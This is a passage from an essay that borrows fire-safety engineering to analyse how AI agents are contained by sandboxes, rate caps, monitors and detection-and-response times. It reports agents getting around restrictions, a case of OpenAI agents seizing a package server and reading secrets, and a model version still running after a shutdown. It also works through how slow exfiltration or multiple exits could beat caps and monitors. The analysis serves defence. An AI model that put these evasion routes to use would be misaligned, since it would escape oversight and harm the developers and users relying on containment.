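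If the attacker has to choose on these odds, they choose B, and the defender should prepare only for B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. In 60% of cases it would, and they use it. In the other 40% they switch to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is then

B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

both lightly: (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000

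The defender's estimates for A and B are the same, but the better defence is different because how much the attacker can learn before acting has changed. An agent can often learn whether a route is open by trying it, so a company that guards only the most likely exit makes the same mistake as the defender who prepares only for B.

Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of attack probabilities that fits what the defender knows, and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In an earlier paper, Cox suggests predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing a defence based on those predictions. For an AI agent, either approach would mean assuming that the agent will find any opening that exists, and limiting what it can reach through each one.

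Probability is still useful for deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attacker knows what they intend but is unsure about the system, while the owner is unsure about the attackers. To the owner, the time of the first successful intrusion is as uncertain as the time of a breakdown. They accept that the pattern of intrusions changes after the first success, since intruders may exploit a newly found hole intensively until someone fixes it. They also think the probabilities are hard to estimate, especially for a single attack by a hostile government, though vandalism by large numbers of people produces enough data for a forecast.

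Some measures have to change, however. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, argued that a failure rate per year suits accidental breaches but seldom deliberate ones, because a system that nobody attacks could run forever without a breach. They proposed instead measuring the probability that a system resists an attack of a given effort, where effort can include money, skill and hours spent studying a similar system elsewhere. For agents, the number of attempts is a convenient unit of effort. Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark already reports one attack success rate for a single attempt and a higher one for 100.

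### Accidents and persistence

Many agent failures are accidents, as when an agent misreads a log and deletes the wrong folder without searching for a gap in its containment. A company that runs thousands of similar tasks can count such errors and use the average, much as an insurer uses fire losses. Littlewood and colleagues likewise thought that ordinary reliability methods could handle accidental breaches.

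But an agent that runs into a restriction by accident can then search for a way around it. When Davidovich and colleagues' restrictions stopped agents from installing a tool normally, some built it from source code instead, only to finish the task and without being asked to defeat a restriction. Whether the average from fire statistics applies therefore depends more on whether the agent gives up when blocked than on whether anyone means harm.

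A few persistent agents can account for a large share of escapes. Suppose that 1,000 agents a year reach a boundary with ten doors like those above. Of these, 950 try one door and give up if it is closed, and the other 50 try all ten. About 95 of the first group and 33 of the second get through, so 5% of the agents account for about a quarter of the escapes. The persistent agents may also do more damage after escaping.

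An agent can also alter the barrier, as OpenAI's agents did when they took control of the package server. A fire can burn through a door but can't remove its closer, whereas an agent may be able to disable a control or grant itself an exception. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the method behind their account of decaying controls assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would not be true of an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring.

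### A hazard that changes with each model

Fire hazards also change, but they change one building at a time, and an inspector can look for the changes. A storage room becomes more dangerous when a hotel fills it with foam mattresses instead of chairs, and the cladding on Grenfell Tower gave a kitchen fire a new way to spread. A new AI model can change the hazard overnight in every place that uses it.

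Carlucci and colleagues point out that the monitors are still calibrated to the old model when this happens. They propose requiring companies to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the new model to what the existing safeguards can handle. Leveson recommends, more generally, writing down the assumptions that a design's safety depends on and watching for signs that they no longer hold, because most accidents follow a change in those assumptions. Such a list might have prompted AISI to reconsider open internet access sooner.

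Weak models can use a connection left open by mistake as well as strong ones can, so the rate of escapes through such mistakes might stay fairly stable from one model to the next. The rate at which agents find unknown flaws in a server would probably change more between models. A record that mixed the two would soon be out of date. The NFPA combines five years of fires, and doing the same for agents would average together models with very different abilities.

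Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, also warn that capabilities are changing faster than anyone can reliably assess the risks. They still try to adapt a probabilistic method to AI because, they argue, current assessments often rely on selective tests and undocumented assumptions.

### How many trials are enough

Koffel could draw on an estimated 273,400 fires, but Carlucci and colleagues note that catastrophic loss of control over an AI system has no precedent. There is also no accepted way to break such an event into steps whose probabilities can be estimated. *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience* describes the same difficulty with deliberate attacks in general, where historical data are scarce and future attacks may not resemble past ones.

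Limits on AI agents are easier to test than fire protections, because a company can stage attempts to breach them without destroying property. If a limit fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it holds in all *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no failures in *n* attempts can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a limit fails less than once in 100 attempts therefore takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Anthropic's first search of its cyber tests covered 141,006 runs, so a large developer can run tests on this scale.

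Thirty thousand runs of one model may not be independent. If they repeat the same few ideas, they provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent attempts would. A test result also applies only to the model, configuration and amount of effort tested, and a single update can change all three.

Testing also becomes impractical when the required failure rate is very low. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives one failure in a billion hours as an example requirement for a critical system. By the same formula, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of safety software but notes that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

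### What safety engineers would do instead

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on critical systems such as aircraft controls, think that random testing and attempts to break an AI model from outside give very little confidence in it. They would put a guard around the model, a separate and much simpler program that checks the system's behaviour as it runs. Engineers can establish with strong evidence that the guard itself is correct. A guard works best where checking a result is easier than producing it. An allowlist proxy is a good example of such a guard.

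When they wrote, none of the corporate or national AI safety frameworks they had examined mentioned guards. Those frameworks relied on weak testing and on adjusting the model itself, which in their view "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". The criticism applies less to companies' practice now, since Anthropic and others put their agents in sandboxes.

A guard can work correctly and still enforce the wrong rule. Bloomfield and Rushby say that accidents involving modern aircraft have come from mistakes in the safety requirements, not from a failure to verify that the system met them. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. The allowlists in Claude Cowork and the Kimi K3 test also failed because they enforced the wrong rule.

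Nuclear engineers specify the worst credible events, such as the largest tsunami, and design the plant to withstand them. This method suits a hazard that seeks out weak points because the method doesn't depend on an average. But Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can list enough such events for AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly states that it is still unclear which hazardous events an analysis of a frontier AI system should identify.

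Leveson departs further from the fire engineers' approach by defining risk in terms of how well a system's controls can enforce its safety constraints, instead of the probability and severity of failures. In her method, STPA, analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and look for ways each command could be unsafe, even if nothing has broken. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to a published plan for controlling AI. When Carlucci and colleagues used STPA, one danger they found was that an order to stop an agent could come too late because the company's decision procedure is slow. A fault tree could easily miss this, since every part would have worked as designed.

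Her approach is better at finding such problems than at deciding how much to spend on each. Rough probabilities can help with that decision, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that the estimates needn't be accurate. A claim that one design is more reliable than another may hold across a wide range of estimates.

Containment also has some support from Leveson's side. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, remark that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. But they rank add-on protection systems among the least effective and most expensive safety measures and, like the chemical engineers, prefer removing the hazard.

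### What an operator can borrow

The percentages in fire statistics do not apply to AI agents. Fire records are no evidence that a sandbox contains an agent 90% of the time, or that a monitor is as reliable as a sprinkler. Only the premise about neglect holds well enough to be useful. It concerns the causes of failure rather than their frequency, and an operator can use those causes as a list of things to look for.

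| In a building | Around an agent |
|---|---|
| Someone closes the sprinkler valve | Someone switches off the sandbox or leaves a connection open |
| People wedge a door that gets in their way | Staff grant an exception because a limit blocks their work |
| Installers leave a cable hole above the ceiling | A shared server or connector leads around the boundary |
| The sprinklers suit the room's previous contents | The limits suit a less capable model |
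| No close equivalent | The agent finds an unknown flaw or alters the barrier |

Fire engineers' methods of measurement also apply to AI agents. For each attempt that reaches a limit, an operator can separately record whether the limit was in place (reliability) and whether it worked (efficacy).

Regular testing is just as useful for agents, but the risk has to be calculated differently. Suppose that someone accidentally opens a network rule once every two years on average. The λ*T*/2 formula gives a 2% chance that the rule is open at a random moment with monthly checks, and less than 0.1% with daily checks. These figures apply to a single accident, such as a fire, that happens at a random time. An agent that runs all year and keeps trying the connection will find every gap that lasts long enough, and the chance of at least one gap in a year is 39% (1 − e^(−0.5)). More frequent checks don't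 lower that chance, but they shorten the average gap from about two weeks with monthly checks to half a day with daily ones.

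## How passive limits buy time for an active response

The best reason to combine passive and active containment is that the passive limit then has to hold only until the active response takes effect. A half-hour fire door is enough if firefighters put the fire out in 20 minutes. Many limits on agents work the same way. A rate cap can't stop a hijacked agent from reading customer records, but it can keep the number it reads small until someone revokes its credentials.

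Chemical engineers choose fireproofing according to how long firefighters would take to respond. AIChE advises plant designers to estimate the time from the first release of fuel until the fire squad starts fighting the fire. The estimate should assume bad conditions, such as a night shift with responders who have to travel to the site. The fireproofing on key equipment should then last twice as long, so if the squad needs 15 minutes, it should hold for 30.

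### Available and required escape time

Fire engineers similarly compare how long a space stays survivable (the available safe escape time) with how long people need to get out (the required safe escape time). Cooper (1981), in *Estimating Safe Available Egress Time From Fires*, worked out how to calculate the available time for the room where a fire starts. Hot smoke collects under the ceiling in a deepening layer, and the available time ends when the layer comes down to between 1 and 1.5 metres from the floor or gets dangerously hot. In Cooper's illustration, people have at least two minutes to leave the room and four to leave the corridor outside, while a third space stays safe indefinitely.

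Cooper measures the time available for escape and the time required from the moment a detector raises the alarm. Reax Engineering's *ASET/RSET Analysis* measures both from ignition, so its required time includes the time before the alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds one minute after ignition, people need two more minutes to leave, and the room becomes deadly four minutes after ignition. Cooper would compare three minutes available with two required, and Reax Engineering would compare four with three, so both would find a margin of one minute.

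Hopkin, Hopkin and Spearpoint distinguish this margin from a safety factor, a number by which engineers multiply the required time before comparing it with the available time. The room in the example could meet a factor of 1.5 when timed from Cooper's starting point but only 1.33 when timed from ignition, so a safety factor is hard to interpret unless the starting point is given. Under New Zealand's official guidance, *Safety margin in fire safety design* (building.govt.nz), engineers are also expected to test what happens if part of the system fails. If the alarm in the example sounded two minutes late, people would have a minute less than they needed to escape.

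### Detect, delay and respond

Time before the alarm is even less useful against an intruder, who may never set one off. In *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, Purvis (2013) interviewed Mary Lynn Garcia, who worked for years at Sandia National Laboratories and then wrote a well-known textbook on physical security. One of Garcia's principles is that "delay without detection is not effective". If the police take 20 minutes to arrive, the barriers have to hold an intruder for more than 20 minutes after somebody calls the police. A shop that can't build such barriers can instead remove the hazard by taking the cash out of the register overnight. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the US National Nuclear Security Administration on protecting research reactors, still lists "delay after detection" as a principle.

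Sandia turned the principle into a calculation called EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), which Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, programmed for pocket calculators. With one sensor, the chance of interrupting an intruder is

*P*(interrupted) = *P*(detected) × *P*(alarm reaches the guards) × *P*(guards arrive in time, given the alarm)

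EASI finds the last term by comparing the guards' response time with the time the intruder still needs to finish when the sensor goes off. It treats both as normally distributed. With several sensors, a later one matters only if the earlier ones failed to alert the guards.

In Bennett and Sasser's example, a saboteur climbs a fence, crosses open ground and breaks through two locked doors to reach a vital component.

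| Sensor | Chance of detection | Time the saboteur still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera covering the open ground | 30% | 7.6 minutes |
| Sensor behind the outer door | 97% | 3.6 minutes |
| Sensor behind the inner door | 97% | 0.1 minutes |

The guards take four minutes on average, and an alarm reaches them 90% of the time. The camera gives them plenty of time but alerts them in only 27% of cases (0.3 × 0.9). The outer door's sensor rarely misses, but the guards would usually arrive about 24 seconds too late. Allowing for the variation in both times, it leads to an interruption in about 11% of the cases that the camera misses. The inner door's sensor is useless. The overall chance is therefore

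0.27 + 0.73 × 0.11 ≈ 35%

A camera that detected the saboteur 80% of the time would raise this to 75%, and guards who arrived in two minutes would raise it to 91%.

The saboteur spends three minutes on the fence and the first half of the open ground, but these minutes don't count because no sensor could have gone off yet. Even a fence that took an hour to climb would leave the result at 35%. By the same formula, one extra minute at the inner door would raise it to about 87%, because the guards could then usually respond to the outer door's sensor in time. Moving that sensor to go off when the saboteur starts on the outer door, instead of after the door gives way, would raise it to 91%. This would be as good as halving the guards' response time and would need no new barrier.

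An agent's operator can similarly raise an alert when the sandbox refuses a connection, rather than waiting until data leaves. At OpenAI, such an alert would have come before the blocked agent got out through the package server. But agents doing ordinary work also run into restrictions, so the operator should limit the alert to refusals that legitimate tasks rarely cause.

Sandia National Laboratories' *SAVI* (1989), the manual for a later program, uses the term "critical detection point" for the last place where an alarm still gives the guards enough time to respond. In the example, this is the camera, based on average times. SAVI assumes that intruders know the system, avoid detection until they have passed the critical point, and then rush because alarms no longer matter to them. A rate cap is useful against an agent that behaves like this because the agent can't rush even when it no longer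 cares about being noticed.

A response must also succeed once it arrives. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) multiplies the chance that guards interrupt an intruder by the chance that they then overpower the intruder, and rates a whole site by its weakest path. For an AI agent, success means stopping it completely. OpenAI found another version of its model still running six days after it thought it had shut down every version.

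### The most an agent can do before someone stops it

Schwartau applies the same reasoning to computer security with the rule *P* > *D* + *R*, where *P* is how long the protection holds, *D* is the time to detect an attack and *R* is the time to react. In one illustration, a shop's window offers no protection, and detection and reaction together take 121 seconds. A thief then has 121 seconds inside, and the loss depends on how much they can carry off in that time.

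A rate cap sets how much an agent can carry off. By the token-bucket rule, with burst *b* and refill rate *r*, the most an agent can do before someone stops it is

*b* + *r*(*D* + *R*)

Suppose an attacker hijacks a customer support agent whose cap lets it open four customer records immediately and 30 an hour after that. The company takes three hours to notice and another hour to revoke the agent's access.

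| Change | Most records the agent can open |
|---|---|
| None | 4 + 30 × 4 = 124 |
| Halve the refill rate | 4 + 15 × 4 = 64 |
| Halve the total delay | 4 + 30 × 2 = 64 |
| Halve the refill rate and the burst | 2 + 15 × 4 = 62 |

Halving the refill rate always reduces the bound by the same amount as halving the delay. Here, either change nearly halves the bound because the burst is small. If the agent could open 200 records at once, either change would reduce the bound only from 320 to 260, and the company would do better to reduce the burst.

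If the company could tolerate losing 49 records, it would have to either lower the cap to about 11 an hour or cut the delay to an hour and a half (4 + 30 × 1.5 = 49), whichever is easier. If the agent needs 30 records an hour to serve customers, the company can only shorten the delay. The company should also base this calculation on its response time on a bad night, as AIChE recommends for fire squads.

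In OpenAI's incident on 19 July 2026, agents read 956 secrets in the 5 hours and 34 minutes between an alert and the start of the shutdown. A cap that allowed ten secrets at once and then ten more an hour would have limited them to 65 in that time, if all the agents had shared it. Reading 65 secrets might still have been serious, since exposing one administrator's password can do more harm than exposing hundreds of others.

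Improving detection should usually come before improving response, because detection tends to take much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case, involving people rather than agents, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They could do this for several weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Halving the detection time would have saved a week or more, compared with 45 minutes for halving the response time.

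The bound assumes that detection time does not depend on the agent's speed, which is not always true. The assumption holds if staff review the logs every evening, so a slower agent does less before the review. But a monitor that checks each action separately may take longer to catch a slower agent, because it has fewer actions to check each hour. If it flags one in 20 suspicious record requests, the agent will open about 20 records before detection, whatever the cap. A lower cap then reduces only what the agent does during the response. With a refill rate of 30 an hour and a one-hour response, the expected loss is about 50 records, and halving the rate reduces it to about 35 rather than to 25.

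### Stealing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights are so large that a cap on outgoing data can delay their theft for a long time. The table shows how long one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, takes to send out.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
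|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |

Ten megabits a second is slow for a data centre, but it can carry about 400 pages of plain text a second. A system that sends out only text can therefore work under a cap that would greatly slow the theft of large files.

Weights also differ from customer records because half a set of weights is probably of little use, whereas every stolen record may harm someone. The developer can therefore prevent most of the harm by stopping the transfer before it finishes, so the transfer only has to take longer than detection and response combined. AISI needed three days to notice its agents' attacks and an hour to stop them. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte of weights would take about three times that long to leave. But one of Anthropic's incidents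 went unnoticed for about seven months, and the cap would have to be about 0.4 megabits a second for the transfer to take that long.

A thief can shorten these times. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the transfer from nine days to a little over two, though the copy is less accurate. If the thief also finds ten exits, each with its own cap of 10 megabits a second, the transfer takes less than six hours. All the exits therefore have to share one cap, as copies of an agent do.

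In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary" controls on outgoing bandwidth to protect its model weights, among more than 100 security measures. The controls limited outgoing traffic and also helped detect theft, because security systems could block traffic when bandwidth use was unusual. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief who had compromised much of its network would still find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected. It did not say what the limits were. To set them, the company had to learn what data normally left its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to problems.

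A bandwidth cap does not stop a thief from carrying out a disk. Anthropic has been building its own data centres and has since added goals for their physical security to its safety roadmap.

### Harm that spreads

Records and weights leave at a steady rate under a cap, but a computer worm spreads faster as it infects more machines. In July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. Two years later, Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated how quickly defenders would have to react to such worms. They used a standard model of epidemics:

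d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*)

Here *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, and β is the rate at which one infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. Each machine infected with Code-Red tried about ten random internet addresses a second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 2³² possible addresses, β was 10 × 360,000 ÷ 2³², or about 0.0008 a second. At that rate, infections double about every 14 minutes at first.

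Moore and colleagues compared two ways to contain a worm. Defenders can block traffic from each machine known to be infected, or identify the worm's code and block any traffic that contains it. The table gives the slowest reaction that would still contain each worm if every network took part. Code-Red counts as contained if it infects at most 1% of vulnerable machines within a day. For the faster worms, the limit is about 10%.

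| Attempts a second by each infected machine | Block infected machines | Block the worm's code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Code-Red) | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | – | 2 minutes |

The paper links the 18 minutes to 10% infection in one passage and to 1% in another, but the growth formula fits 10%. Blocking the worm's code gives defenders more time because they have to identify the code only once, whereas a list of infected machines is always out of date.

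Delay does far more harm when the damage spreads. Suppose a worm starts on one machine and reaches 36,000, a tenth of the total, before filters stop it. If the defenders had reacted in half the time, it would have reached about 200. Halving the worm's rate of attempts would have the same effect, because early growth depends on the rate multiplied by the time.

This makes a passive limit on speed especially useful. Moore and colleagues estimate that a virus throttle like Williamson's on every machine could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten. By their formula, that would extend the 18 minutes to about three hours, long enough for an engineer to plausibly respond. The worm would still spread exponentially, so the throttle would not contain it without a response.

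A quick response can also fail if it leaves gaps. When Moore and colleagues assumed that only the 100 largest networks filtered traffic, the filters covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines. A worm making 100 attempts a second could still infect 18% of the machines through the remaining paths, even if the filters reacted in less than a second.

Harm from agents can spread if they can start other agents or leave instructions that other agents follow. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. They recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. A cap on how many new agents can start each hour would give such measures more time to work.

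### When extra time does not help

A rate cap buys no time against harm that takes a single action, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database. A waiting period between the command and its effect would have helped, like the 48-hour delay on deletions through Railway's dashboard. The wait has to be longer than detection and response together, so 48 hours is enough for a mistake made on Saturday and noticed on Monday morning, but not for one that goes unnoticed for a week. Operators can hold back payments and emails in the same way, although this also delays legitimate ones. They can't recall data that has already left.

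An agent can do harm slowly enough to stay within any practical cap. At 30 records an hour, the hijacked support agent could copy a database of 5,000 customers in a week. At one record an hour it would need about seven months, but it would never come near the cap and its behaviour would look much more normal. For some harms the rate hardly matters, as when a coding agent adds one security flaw to a shop's checkout page.

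If nobody detects the problem, a cap that keeps refilling only postpones the loss. The operator can limit the total with a budget that never refills or a session that expires. If the support agent's access ends after eight hours, it can open at most 244 records (4 + 30 × 8). But the message that hijacked the agent may still be in the queue the next morning, and a new session would let the agent open another 244.

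Delaying a theft can be enough if what is stolen loses its value in the meantime. Copying out a terabyte of weights at 0.1 megabits a second would take about two and a half years, and by then better models would probably be available to anyone. The delay would protect the developer's commercial advantage, but an old model that can help someone build a weapon would still be dangerous.

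## How much two layers add, and when one may be relaxed

Besides providing more time, each layer of containment can back up another. If sprinklers fail, a wall may still contain the fire, and if an agent escapes its sandbox, a monitor may still catch it. How much protection the backup adds depends largely on whether the two layers tend to fail together.

### When one cause defeats both layers

Suppose that a fire wall fails in 20% of fires and the sprinklers fail in 10%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 2% of fires (0.2 × 0.1). But a single cause, such as building work, may sometimes put both out of action, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If this happens in a share *c* of fires, and all other failures are independent, the chance that both layers fail is

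*c* + (0.2 − *c*)(0.1 − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes both layers fail. The second is the chance that both layers fail separately, which shrinks as *c* grows because each layer's total failure rate stays the same.

| How often the shared cause defeats both | How often both fail |
|---|---|
| Never | 2% |
| 1% of fires | 2.7% |
| 5% of fires | 5.8% |
| 10% of fires | 10% |

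In the last row, the sprinklers never fail without the wall failing too, so the wall is useless as a backup.

If the shared cause disables both layers in 5% of fires, improving the layers or adding another hardly helps. Halving the wall's failure rate would lower the chance that every layer fails from 5.8% to 5.3%. Adding a third layer as reliable as the sprinklers, but exposed to the same cause, would lower it to 5.0%. Removing the shared cause would lower it to 0.8%.

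The shared cause can also be the hazard itself. Suppose that two layers have no weakness in common, that one fire in ten is severe, and that each layer fails in 2% of ordinary fires and 82% of severe ones. Each layer then fails in 10% of all fires. Both fail in 6.8%, nearly all of them severe, rather than the 1% given by multiplying the two rates. Agents vary in the same way, since a more capable model may be harder both to confine and to monitor. A company that tests its sandbox and its monitor separately against mostly clumsy attacks and multiplies the two failure rates will probably underestimate how often both fail.

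### Combinations in American fires

Rosenbaum tested how protections combine in a 1996 thesis on US commercial fires from 1989 to 1994. Milke reproduces the results, which give the share of fires that stayed in the room where they began. The third column of the table gives the share predicted if the protections act independently. For example, 41% of fires spread beyond the room with no protection, 23% with construction alone (0.56 times the unprotected rate), and 11% with sprinklers alone (0.27 times). If each protection had the same proportional effect when the other was present, about 6% would spread (41% × 0.56 × 0.27) and 94% would stay in the room.

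| Protection | Stayed in the room | Predicted if independent | Expected loss per fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | – | $33,000 |
| Fire-rated construction | 77% | – | $21,000 |
| Detection | 85% | – | $16,000 |
| Sprinklers | 89% | – | $14,000 |
| Sprinklers and construction | 91% | 94% | $13,000 |
| Detection and construction | 92% | 92% | $12,000 |
| Detection and sprinklers | 92% | 96% | $12,000 |
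| All three | 95% | 98% | $10,000 |

Both two-layer combinations that included sprinklers did worse than predicted. With all three layers, 5% of fires spread beyond the room, over twice the predicted 2%.

How much the extra layers seem to add depends on whether one counts the fires that stay in the room or the fires that spread. Adding construction to sprinklers raises the share that stay by only two percentage points, from 89% to 91%. But it also cuts the share that spread by about a fifth, from 11% to 9%, and adding detection as well cuts that share to 5%.

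Construction seems to help more when there are also detectors, since the share of fires that spread falls from 8% to 5% when it is added to sprinklers and detection. This may be because detectors can release fire doors that magnets hold open. However, the percentages are rounded, and small differences between the groups of buildings could produce the same pattern.

The expected losses match the result of multiplying the share of fires at each stage by an average loss: $7,300 for a fire that stayed in the room, $57,000 for one that stayed on the floor and $70,000 for one that spread further. They are therefore not separate evidence from those shares. The calculation assumes that a fire confined to one room costs the same with or without sprinklers, so it probably understates what sprinklers save.

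Thomas made similar comparisons in *Effectiveness of Fire Safety Components and Systems* (2001). *A review of sprinkler system effectiveness studies*, which describes the 2002 version of this work, reports that Thomas concluded sprinklers alone were generally better than detectors and fire-rated construction together. All three together were measurably better than sprinklers alone, but sometimes not by much. This agrees with Rosenbaum's findings, but Thomas's conclusion about sprinklers alone doesn't, at least for keeping a fire in its room, where Rosenbaum found that detectors and construction did slightly better than sprinklers (92% against 89%).

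### Different buildings, different fires

Both studies compare buildings that differ in more than their fire protection. In six types of building, including offices and schools, Thomas found more civilian injuries per fire with sprinklers than with no protection. Sprinklers are unlikely to injure people, so the buildings or how they were used probably differed.

Such differences can be large. *Analysis of USA Retail Fires* (Thomas, 1997), which covered almost 78,000 fires, found that about 6% spread beyond the room where they started in shops with sprinklers and about 25% in shops without. But the share for all shops also ranged from 12% during the day to 43% at night, presumably because staff and customers put out many fires while a shop is open.

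Time of day cannot explain the whole effect of sprinklers, because even at the safest hour the average share of fires that spread was twice the 6% for shops with sprinklers. But it could easily hide a real difference of two points or create a false one. If one group of shops had an extra tenth of its fires at the worst hour instead of the best, its share of spreading fires would be about three points higher (0.1 × 31).

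Many of the fires also provide no evidence about the protection. In the shops with sprinklers, 69% of fires did not set them off, and 94% of those fires were too small to need them. About 65% of all fires in these shops were therefore too small to test the sprinklers, yet those that stayed in the room count as successes.

The records from Rosenbaum's period, like the data Koffel used, did not indicate whether a fire began in an area with sprinklers. They also did not distinguish sprinklers from other automatic extinguishing systems, according to *U.S. Experience with Sprinklers and Other Fire Extinguish Equipment* (2014). Some of Rosenbaum's fires "with sprinklers" may therefore have started where there were none. That would make sprinklers look less effective than they are and could account for part of the gap between the predicted and actual figures.

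The comparisons are good evidence that sprinklers make a large difference, but they provide little evidence of how much a wall adds in a building that already has sprinklers. A regulator needs to know this before relaxing the requirements for walls.

### A wall that blocks the view

One layer can also make another less effective. For example, the virtual machine around Claude Cowork also keeps out the security software that many companies install on staff computers to detect attacks. To this software, the virtual machine looks like a single opaque program.

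Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company using Cowork therefore gets a stronger barrier but slower detection. If its staff read the logs once a day, an attack inside the virtual machine could go unnoticed for most of a day, even if the usual monitoring software would have raised an alert within minutes.

Isolation can also make monitoring easier, because an agent with only one way out has to send everything through it. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that enforce the rules on files and network access and can also inspect what the tools return. But a proxy that does both jobs is a common cause of failure, because an agent that took control of it, as OpenAI's agents did with their package server, might escape both the limit and the monitor.

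At NIST's 1993 workshop, John Hall of the NFPA noted that compartmentation can also support or undercut sprinklers, so each has to be designed with the other in mind. A wall can keep a fire small enough for a few sprinklers to control, but a partition added later can shield the fire from the water.

### The fire at Wang Fuk Court

On 26 November 2025, a fire killed 168 people at Wang Fuk Court, a Hong Kong housing estate of eight 32-storey blocks. All eight were surrounded by scaffolding and netting for a renovation. The public inquiry's evidence shows how one maintenance project can disable several kinds of protection.

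The first loss was the alarm. The Standard's *Oversight failures exposed as fire safety systems found disabled for months* reports that a single main switch supplied both the fire alarm and the hydrants and hose reels. The property management company had turned it off, and the systems had been out of operation for over six months. The alarms were off in seven of the eight blocks, according to China Daily (2026). The company turned off the switch to accommodate the renovation contractor, SCMP reports, and someone had also drained the firefighting water tanks. A witness told the inquiry that workers could have switched off the individual pumps and left the alarm running, China Daily reports.

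The renovation also breached a barrier that protected residents from smoke. Workers needed a way onto the scaffolding, but a law meant to prevent falls prohibited them from climbing up the outside. SCMP's *Hong Kong’s Tai Po fire tragedy* reports that movable boards therefore replaced fireproof windows in the emergency staircases.

*It could send several hundred people to their deaths* (Apps, 2026) reconstructs the first half-hour from the inquiry's report. A camera recorded traces of smoke at 2.33 pm, and a resident called the fire service at 2.50. The netting caught fire at about 2.58, and flames reached the roof in less than a minute. Smoke came through the openings and filled both staircases almost at once.

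The loss of the alarm and the loss of the windows made each other worse. A working alarm set off at the time of the 2.50 call would have given residents of the first block about eight minutes before smoke filled the stairs, and intact windows might have kept the stairs usable for longer. Foam boards over the windows of the flats also prevented residents from seeing the fire for themselves. Most victims died from inhaling smoke, according to AsiaOne's *Hong Kong's housing minister resigns after fire investigation finds inadequate oversight* (2026).

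Safeguards against this kind of decay existed but did not work. RTHK (2026) reports that the rules allow hydrants and hoses to be out of use for a fortnight, but contractors repeatedly applied for extensions. A time limit on an agent's session has the same weakness if a script renews the session automatically. The inquiry also criticised a government inspection unit for telling contractors in advance when it would visit, which gives them time to hide a fault.

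A company could lose several layers of containment at once while moving its agents to a new network over a weekend. Engineers might open a broad connection to copy files, pause the monitoring because it would raise thousands of false alarms, and give themselves administrator access to both. Each step is reasonable, but for two days the agents have neither a tight boundary nor anyone watching. The company could avoid this by pausing the agents during the move, or by never weakening the boundary and the monitoring at the same time.

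### Sprinklers in exchange for walls

Building codes often let an owner who installs sprinklers use less fire-resistant construction. Under the 2012 International Building Code, which many American states and cities adopt with amendments, a building with sprinklers can be one storey taller, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Active, passive protection and building codes*. The permitted area can increase by up to 300% for a one-storey building and 200% for a taller one. Codes also allow longer distances to an exit in buildings with sprinklers, according to FacilitiesNet's *Balanced Approach to Fire Safety*.

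Opponents of these exchanges usually call for "balanced design". The Portland Cement Association's *Fire Safe Buildings and Masonry Codes* uses the term for an appropriate combination of fire-resistant walls and floors, sprinklers and smoke detection. William Koffel, who challenged the 96% figure for sprinkler reliability, says in Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Balancing passive, active fire protection* that some people take "balanced" to mean one of everything. He prefers to define it as proper proportion, but that definition doesn't specify how much of each layer a building needs.

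In Rosenbaum's figures, fires stayed in the room where they started in 77% of cases with fire-rated construction alone, 89% with sprinklers alone, and 91% with both. Relaxing the construction rules may therefore make the public safer overall if the savings pay for sprinklers that owners would not otherwise have installed. Kelly, writing for the sprinkler trade, adds that a sprinkler can detect a fire as well as contain and control it. He wants designers to be free to choose the cheaper of two successful methods, though he accepts that some buildings need both.

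The argument is much weaker where the law already requires sprinklers. Relaxing the walls then adds no protection, so it is justified only if the money saved is worth the extra risk. Koffel notes that people have proposed both kinds of change at American code hearings.

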